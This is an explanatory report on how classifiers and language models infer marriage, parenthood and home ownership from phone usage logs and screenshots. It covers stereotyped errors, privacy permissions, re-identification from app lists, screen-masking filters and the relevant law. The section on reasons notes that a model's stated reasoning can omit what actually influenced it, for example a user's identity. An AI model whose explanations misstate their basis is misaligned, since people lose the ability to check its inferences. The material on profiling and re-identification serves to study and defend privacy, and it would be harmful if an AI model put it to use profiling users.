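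Asking a model beforehand how well it would do was not a reliable guide either. The spread of its scores was a better guide, and measuring it doesn't require labels. A model that gives nearly everybody the same score has probably found little to go on. On a task that suited the model, it was usually right about the people with the most extreme scores, so a developer could keep only those answers, even if the scores were wrong as probabilities.

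### Stereotypes

Classifiers and language models both rely on generalisations about groups, but a language model learns them mostly from what people have written. When that writing is out of date or comes from another country, the language model will tend to be wrong about the same kinds of people.

In the ChatGPT histories that Zaman and Garimella studied, Llama mistook 165 of the 360 women for men, often citing their questions about software or finance. It placed many Pakistanis and Nigerians in the United States or Britain because they wrote fluent English or had technical skills. It got the age wrong for all 59 people aged 45 or over, and treated interests such as 3D modelling as signs of youth.

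Trained classifiers can fail in the same way, because their training data contains few examples of small groups. On the travel diaries, one of the three classifiers did not identify anyone between 45 and 64, while GPT-4o found 30% of them. Labelled data from more people over 45 would probably help a classifier, but a language model used without examples applies the same assumptions to every country and every phone.

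Stereotypes can also distort probabilities. In Cruz and colleagues' census test, Mixtral 8x22B gave Black people scores averaging 0.17 lower than those of Asian people who were equally likely to have a high income. Most other models had much smaller gaps, some in the opposite direction. Peters and Matz found that GPT-4 rated women as more open, conscientious and extraverted than men, although the women's own answers showed no such differences. Women may write differently on Facebook, so stereotyping is only one possible explanation.

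Given the invented log, a language model might assume that the person who reads the school's messages is a mother in her thirties, when the phone could belong to a grandfather who takes the children to school. This is also a prediction, but the errors about older people make it plausible.

### Repeatability

Once trained, the classifier will return 55% for this log every time, but a language model's answer to the same log can vary. Peters and Matz asked for each personality rating three times, and the correlation between rounds ranged from 0.73 to 0.96. Developers can make a model's choice of words less random by lowering a setting called temperature. In the study of the ten students' feelings, Gemini still gave slightly different answers each time with temperature set to zero.

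The wording and layout of the question can also affect a language model's answer. Cruz and colleagues put the two income answers in both orders and averaged the scores, because language models sometimes favour an answer for its position. An assistant that asked only once each time might infer in one session that this phone's owner is married and in another that they are divorced, and store both inferences.

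Averaging several answers removes some of this randomness but not the errors that all the answers share. In *HouseholdBench*, averaging 16 answers from two untrained Qwen models reduced their errors on ordinary numerical tasks by only 1–3%. Most of their mistakes must therefore have been consistent across answers, so repeating the question would not reveal them.

### Reasons that may not be the real ones

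A logistic regression's weights show exactly how it reached its answer. Anyone with the weights can check that deleting ClassDojo from the log lowers the total from 0.22 to −0.18 and the probability from 55% to about 46%, which changes the answer to "single". The weights don't show why ClassDojo's users tend to be married, and more complicated classifiers, such as neural networks, are much harder to interpret.

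A language model can explain its inferences in plain English, which is more convenient but less trustworthy. Its explanation might cite Tinder use on alternate weekends as the evidence for a divorce, even though the model would have given the same answer for anyone who used both a school app and a dating app. The explanation is more text from the same model and may not describe the calculation that produced the answer.

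Zaman and Garimella had Llama write two or three sentences of reasoning before each answer. This made the answers more accurate, so the reasoning must have affected some of them. The stereotypes in the reasoning also fit the pattern of errors, but they may not have caused those errors. A model's reasoning can also omit something that influenced it. In Zhong and colleagues' experiments, the user's identity affected how confident Claude was, but its reasoning hardly ever mentioned who the user was.

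One way to test the reason a language model gives for an inference is to change the log. If the model's answer attributes the inference of children to ClassDojo, someone could delete ClassDojo from the log and repeat the question several times, because the answers vary. If the model still infers children, ClassDojo was not necessary for that conclusion, though it may have contributed. Changing the log to show Tinder use every weekend would similarly test whether use on alternate weekends led to the inference of divorce. If the model still inferred divorce but explained it differently, the alternate weekends were probably not the reason.

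## What limits such inference: permissions, filtering and law

Inferring a trait from a usage log requires access to the log. Access was easy in 2015, when Frey and colleagues' personality test read people's installation histories. VICE reported that Android apps of that period needed no permission to see the full list of installed apps.

### Who can read the records on a phone

Android hides most installed apps from any app built for Android 11 or later, according to Android Developers' *Declare package visibility needs*. A developer can make specific apps visible by naming them in advance or by describing a task they can perform, such as sharing images. To see every installed app, an app needs a special permission.

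Google's *Use of the broad package (App) visibility (QUERY_ALL_PACKAGES) permission* sets out which apps on Google Play may use this permission. An app qualifies only if its main purpose depends on seeing every other installed app, as with antivirus programs, file managers and browsers. Google may make temporary exceptions for gambling apps, which must follow rules about location, and for banking apps and digital wallets, which may use the list only for security. The banking exception does not cover personal lending. Developers may not use the permission to collect lists of installed apps to sell or to share for advertising.

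These rules leave a gap, because a classifier doesn't need the whole list of installed apps. Malmi and Weber published the weights of 16 apps for predicting marriage. A shopping app that named those 16 in advance could check for each one and calculate a rough score without the special permission. Google's general rules on user data would still apply, but the operating system wouldn't block the check.

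The usage log has stronger protection, because an app can read it only if the phone's owner grants permission in the Settings app, according to Android Developers. But an owner who grants this permission to an app that limits screen time may not realise that the log also contains clues about whether they are married.

Apple is stricter, and an Apple engineer says in *How can I access app usage data from other apps in iOS?* that iPhones have no general way for one app to monitor others. The engineer names two exceptions, which are tools for managing phones that belong to an organisation and the Screen Time tools, which Apple intends for parents and children. Eke's *What No One Tells You About Building with Apple's Screen Time API* shows that even the Screen Time tools reveal little to a developer, describing codes that hide which apps a person uses and components that cannot connect to the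 internet. However, for customers in the European Union, Apple documents a function that appears to give an app the activity data itself.

The 2018 version of Apple's app store rules, quoted in MacRumors' *Apple's New App Store Guidelines Restrict Apps From Harvesting Data* (2018), also forbids developers to collect information about a user's other apps for analytics or advertising. iPhone owners can still choose to report some of their own app use, as one sec's automations showed.

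All these restrictions apply to outside apps. Google, Apple and phone manufacturers write the software that keeps the records, so they don't depend on permissions in the same way. Popular Science's *Apple knows exactly how much you use its apps* reports research finding that Apple's App Store recorded what people tapped, which apps they searched for and how long they looked at each one, even if they had switched off iPhone analytics. Those records cover only use of the store, but searching for pregnancy apps could reveal as much as opening one. Other companies record app use without going through the phone's permission system, as China Telecom did in Ren and colleagues' study and Alipay did with its mini-apps.

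### Why traits survive when names are removed

A company may delete people's names before sharing their records, but this does not prevent the inferences, which depend on the apps people use. Replacing the apps' names with codes would hinder a language model, but someone who knew the marital status of a few hundred people in the data could still train a classifier.

Deleting names may not keep people anonymous either. Achara, Acs and Castelluccia (2015), in *On the Unicity of Smartphone Applications*, studied the installed apps of 54,893 Android users over seven months. Any four of a person's apps were enough to single that person out more than 95% of the time, and the complete list was unique for 99% of users.

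The 95% depends heavily on the size of the group. Suppose four apps are each on one phone in 20, and having one of them doesn't make a person more likely to have another. Then one phone in 160,000 has all four. In a group of 54,893 people, we would expect 0.3 such phones, so anyone who has all four apps is probably the only one. In a group of 3.5 million, we would expect 22 such phones.

In *Temporal Limits of Privacy in Human Behavior* (2018), which used data on 3,556,083 people, four random apps identified only 21.8% of them. The researchers counted only apps that people had used during a month, which may also have affected the result. When they used the apps' popularity to choose which four to look for, the share rose to 91.2%. An app that one person in 10,000 uses rules out far more people than one that half of them use.

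Someone trying to identify a user this way must already know some of the user's apps, perhaps from seeing the user's phone or from another data set that includes names. Once they find the right record, they can attach the user's name to everything a classifier infers from it.

Deleting what people say about themselves is also not enough to prevent inference. Zaman and Garimella removed such messages from ChatGPT histories, including those that declared a family role (such as "As a single mother"), but Llama could still infer traits from the rest. Among people whose gender it eventually inferred correctly and consistently, it typically needed only the first 5% of their messages, the smallest portion tested, compared with 70% for age.

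The model may have predicted countries well partly because the messages were incompletely cleaned. The paper's introduction describes software that removes the names of people and places, but according to its methods section, the software was used only for a separate count of personal disclosures. A message that mentioned Lagos might therefore have stayed in the data. The study did not cover marriage, parenthood or property. It did test income predictions for 212 Indian participants, with a weighted F1 of 0.56 from ChatGPT histories and 0.62 from Google searches, which people also produce without meaning to describe their finances.

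### Hiding parts of the screen

Some assistants operate a phone by sending screenshots to a model on a company's servers. A screenshot of the home screen shows some of the installed apps, even when permissions restrict access to the full list.

In *PriMobiBench*, Cen, Cong and colleagues (2026) measured how much the company, or anyone else with access to the screenshots, could learn by asking a model to profile the user. They invented 50 people with 25 traits each, including marital status and income level but not parenthood or home ownership. They chose a few traits for each person, such as occupation, and had a language model fill in the rest to match.

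A program then carried out typical tasks in 16 Android apps, and the researchers planted facts about the invented people in the screenshots. They entered most of these in the apps themselves and used an image generator to add the other 32%. The result was 320 recorded tasks with an average of 11.4 screenshots, each task containing about 7–10 planted facts. Five models examined the screenshots one by one and then wrote a profile of the user:

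| Model | All traits right | Traits stated on screen | Traits that required inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 69.5% | 83.3% | 59.1% |
| GLM-4.5V | 60.3% | 76.2% | 48.3% |
| Qwen2.5VL-72B | 56.2% | 81.7% | 37.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 47.6% | 62.1% | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5VL-7B | 40.1% | 58.9% | 25.9% |

The paper's headline figure of 60–70% describes the two best models and includes facts they could read directly. For social traits, which include marital status and occupation, even the best models were right only 62–67% of the time. Without a majority baseline, meaning the accuracy of always guessing the most common answer, it is hard to tell how much of that result came from guessing.

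GPT-5-mini did much better on income, scoring above 80%, though income was among the hardest traits for classifiers to predict from app use. One reason is that the screenshots could show income directly. Another is that a language model had given each invented person an income that matched their job more closely than real people's incomes do, so a second language model with similar assumptions could guess it.

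Cen and colleagues describe the score as the share of all a person's traits that the model got right. But 69.5% of 25 traits is about 17, and the screenshots contained only 7–10 traits. Since GPT-5-mini could hardly have guessed people's phone numbers, the score probably covers only traits that the screenshots gave some evidence of.

The results do not seem to depend on the planting. GPT-5-mini scored 72.4% on unaltered, hand-labelled screenshots and 65.2% on iPhone screenshots. Cen and colleagues also had models profile the same person five times from the same screenshots, keeping their earlier answers, and Qwen2.5VL-7B improved from 33.7% to 52.3%. This shows the value of further attempts rather than further evidence, though they attribute it to accumulating context.

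#### What masking costs

Cen and colleagues then tried to hide private details before the screenshots left the user's control. A smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B, divided each screen into elements such as icons and lines of text, judged whether each was private and whether the task required it, and blurred the ones to hide. They compared this with a cruder method that masked private areas without first identifying the elements:

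| What the filter hid | Fall in profiling success | Fall in correct actions by the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Private areas, crudely masked | 17–26% | 27–34% |
| Every private element | 35–58% | 15–20% |
| Only private elements the task didn't need | 31–47% | 6–10% |

According to the paper's summary, masking reduced profiling "by up to 58%" for a loss of about 8% in performance, but these figures come from different rows, and the 58% applies to the weakest model. Hiding only the unneeded elements cut GPT-5-mini's success from 69.5% to 47.2%, so it could still recover almost half of the profile.

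The filter lowered the rate at which one assistant chose the right action from 94.3% to 88.4%, and the effect on whole tasks may be larger. If a task took 11 actions, all of which had to be right, and errors were independent, the assistant would complete 52% of tasks without the filter and 26% with it. Real assistants can recover from some mistakes, so the difference should be smaller in practice. The filter also took 19.7 seconds per screenshot on a powerful graphics card, which makes it far too slow for a phone.

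*CAPED* (Shen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar filter on whole tasks. The filter first identifies what the user's request requires, then hides content according to the type of screen: nothing in the settings, images in a photo gallery, and both text and images in a chat. Finally, it uncovers whatever matches the request. In one test, the assistant has to buy sunglasses from a shop that also recommends pregnancy and baby products. The filter leaves the sunglasses visible and hides the recommendations.

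The researchers planted private facts in 28 tasks and had a model look for them in the screenshots. The leakage score is the share of facts unrelated to the task that the model found, with clues to parenthood counting double and those about health or money triple. It includes only tasks the assistant completed, so a filter gets no credit for making the assistant fail:

| Protection | Tasks completed | Leakage |
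|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 28 | 0.766 |
| Names and similar text replaced | 24 of 28 | 0.752 |
| Full filter | 25 of 28 | 0.268 |
| Filter that ignored the user's request | 9 of 28 | 0.028 |

Replacing names did almost nothing to reduce leakage, since a baby product in a list of recommendations reveals just as much after names are replaced. The full filter worked well overall but much less well in real email, file and photo services, where leakage fell only from 0.433 to 0.347. It also treats any app it has no rule for as public, so it might show everything in a new app for separated parents. On 116 ordinary tasks with no planted facts, the assistant completed 77 without the filter and 64 with it.

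Both filters depend on recognising what is private, and models are not good at this. *GUIGuard-Bench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on screenshots from 241 recorded tasks. On Android, the models correctly detected whether a screenshot contained anything private 89.0% of the time, but located only 52.9% of the private elements. They both located an element and correctly labelled its category, risk and relevance to the task only 8.8% of the time. One model's results were also broken down by category, and it did worst on elements that allow inferences and profiling, finding 2.4% of them.

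Nobody seems to have tested a filter that hides revealing details in usage logs. To explain why a battery runs down so fast, an assistant might need each app's running time but not its name. For other requests, a filter could remove obvious clues such as ClassDojo and Tinder. Removing them would probably hinder a language model more than a classifier, which can also draw on Walmart, Snapchat and hundreds of other apps that few people would think to hide.

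### Instructions, and what users want

Developers can also tell an assistant not to infer or store certain traits. When OpenAI introduced ChatGPT's memory in 2024, it said it was steering ChatGPT away from remembering sensitive details, such as health, unless users asked. Google has a similar aim for Gemini. In both cases, it is unclear whether marriage, children or a mortgage would count as sensitive. Such instructions also work only partly. In *InferPriv*, assistants still gave away clues despite them.

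Another approach is to let users decide, for instance, which services to connect to Gemini. But people often can't foresee what a model will infer. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 Americans short invented comments, each of which revealed one of eight traits to a language model. More than 60% recognised when a comment revealed relationship status, compared with 40% expected from guessing. Only 21% recognised when one revealed an occupation. The average across all eight traits was 48%.

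Participants then tried to rewrite the comments so that a model could no longer infer the trait. They succeeded 28% of the time, while ChatGPT succeeded 50% of the time. Most people rephrased the comment but kept the clue. Even after a privacy tool removed a clue by changing "my wife" to "a family member", the model still inferred that the writer was married, on the grounds that people with families tend to be of an age to marry. Usage logs are even harder to control, because people can't reword them and can only stop using an app or refuse access to the log.

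Cen and colleagues found that 16 people who looked at the screenshots from *PriMobiBench* also missed some of the risks. The models had correctly inferred a trait in 32% of the cases where participants thought it was not at risk or were unsure.

People do not necessarily object to such inferences when they see them. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 ChatGPT users what a profiling system, adapted from one by Shaikh and colleagues, could infer from their conversations. Each participant rated about 12 inferences. Participants chose half of these, and the system chose the other half as especially sensitive. Average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, although 14 of the 18 participants were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

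Comfort was lowest, at 1.74, for inferences that people found both surprising and intrusive. Some objected because an inference was wrong, much as Priva-See's participants were less comfortable with inaccurate statements. Others accepted that an inference was right but saw no reason for ChatGPT to make it. One participant, who used ChatGPT mainly for work, said, "I just don't think that it needs to remember stuff about family".

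Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the company that runs the assistant, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside apps that act on the user's behalf. These averages may not hold for the general public, because there were only 18 participants and most used language models daily. But they suggest that a single switch for allowing or forbidding inferences would suit few people, since someone may want restaurant suggestions for a family of four without telling advertisers about the children.

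### What the law covers

#### The European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A company's inference that a particular customer is married fits this definition, even if the inference is wrong. The company needs a legal basis for making the inference, must generally disclose it if the customer asks, and must stop using it for direct marketing if the customer objects.

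The GDPR gives people some rights over inferred data, so Zaman and Garimella go too far when they repeat an argument by the legal scholars Wachter and Mittelstadt that it gives virtually no protection against such data. Some of these rights are hard to use, though. A customer can have a false record of a marriage corrected, but it is less clear how they would show that a 55% probability of being married is wrong.

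Companies need explicit consent or another specific exception to process "special categories" of data, which include health, religion, ethnicity, political opinions and sexual orientation. Marital status, parenthood and property are not on the list, but the EU's Court of Justice has ruled that data can fall into a special category if it indirectly reveals information of that kind.

Case C-184/20, decided in 2022, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required some people's declarations of interests, including their partners' names, to be published online. The EU Court of Justice held that the GDPR's stricter rules for sensitive data applied because a partner's name could reveal sexual orientation. By the same reasoning, those rules would cover an inference that a woman has a wife, but not necessarily an inference that she is married.

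Case C-252/21, decided in 2023, is closer to app-usage logs because it concerned Meta's records of Facebook users' visits to other companies' websites and apps. The Court held that such records fall under the stricter rules if they reveal, for example, someone's health or sexual orientation, even if the information is wrong or the company did not want it. If a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them, the stricter rules apply to all of the data, even if only one item is sensitive. A usage log that includes a pregnancy app or a gay dating app could therefore fall under the stricter rules, even if the company only wanted to find homeowners.

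The Court went further in 2024, holding in case C-21/23 that an online order for medicines sold only in pharmacies is health data even if the customer may be buying them for someone else. But in 2025 it decided in case C-413/23 P that data without names are not always personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying the people. The European Commission proposed writing a similar principle into the GDPR that November. How much this would exempt app lists depends on how easily the recipient could match them to names, so it matters whether four apps identify 22% of people or 95%.

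#### California

California's privacy law counts inferences as personal information when a business uses them to build a profile of a consumer. In a 2022 opinion, the state's attorney general gave "married" and "homeowner" as examples of inferences and concluded that consumers can ask to see any that a business holds about them.

As in the EU, neither trait is on the law's list of sensitive information. Consumers have an additional right to limit how a business uses information on that list, but only if the business uses it to infer characteristics. A company's purpose can therefore matter in California in cases where, after C-252/21, it would not in the EU.

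#### Lending and housing

US federal law regulates decisions more than the inferences behind them. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 forbids lenders to discriminate by marital status. At the time, many banks would not lend to a married woman without her husband's signature. The act's regulations also forbid lenders to use statistics about how likely a group of people is to have children, or to assume that an applicant will lose income by having them. A lender may still ask how many dependants an applicant supports.

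The Fair Housing Act forbids landlords and sellers to discriminate by "familial status", which mainly means having children under 18 at home. Congress added this protection in 1988 because many landlords refused to rent to families. In 2019 the US housing department applied the rule to inferred parenthood when it charged Facebook with letting advertisers hide housing adverts from people whom Facebook had classified as parents.

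| Rule | Harm it addresses | Marriage | Parenthood | Home ownership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU special categories | exposure of sensitive facts | only if it reveals something else, such as orientation | not in itself, but pregnancy counts as health | no |
| California's right to limit use | unwanted use of sensitive facts | no | not in itself | no |
| US credit law | unfair refusal of loans | yes | partly | no |
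| US housing law | exclusion from homes | no | yes, for children under 18 | no |

A lender's use of a trait can be hard to prove when the trait appears nowhere in its records. Suppose a lender trains a classifier to predict missed payments from app use, and the classifier gives lower scores to people with dating apps. The lender may then reject more single people without inferring that anyone is single. A lender that deliberately used dating apps as a proxy for being single would be discriminating. Without such intent, a challenge would have to rest on the effects of the scores, but in November 2025 the US consumer-finance regulator proposed removing the effects test from its lending rules.

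#### The gap for property

Home ownership has the least protection of the three traits. Banning lenders from considering it would make little sense, since a house is an asset they can recover if the borrower doesn't pay. But if a data broker sells an inference about ownership for use in deciding on a loan, an insurance policy or a tenancy, the US Fair Credit Reporting Act can give the person a right to dispute it, for example when a tenant is wrongly recorded as an owner or an owner as a tenant.

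That law does not generally cover advertising or prices. A shop could infer from app use which customers owned homes, and charge them more, without breaking any of the four rules in the table. EU law requires online sellers to tell consumers when they personalise prices automatically, and New York passed a law in 2025 that requires a similar notice. A customer who saw the notice would know that the price was personalised, but not necessarily that the shop had inferred they owned a home.
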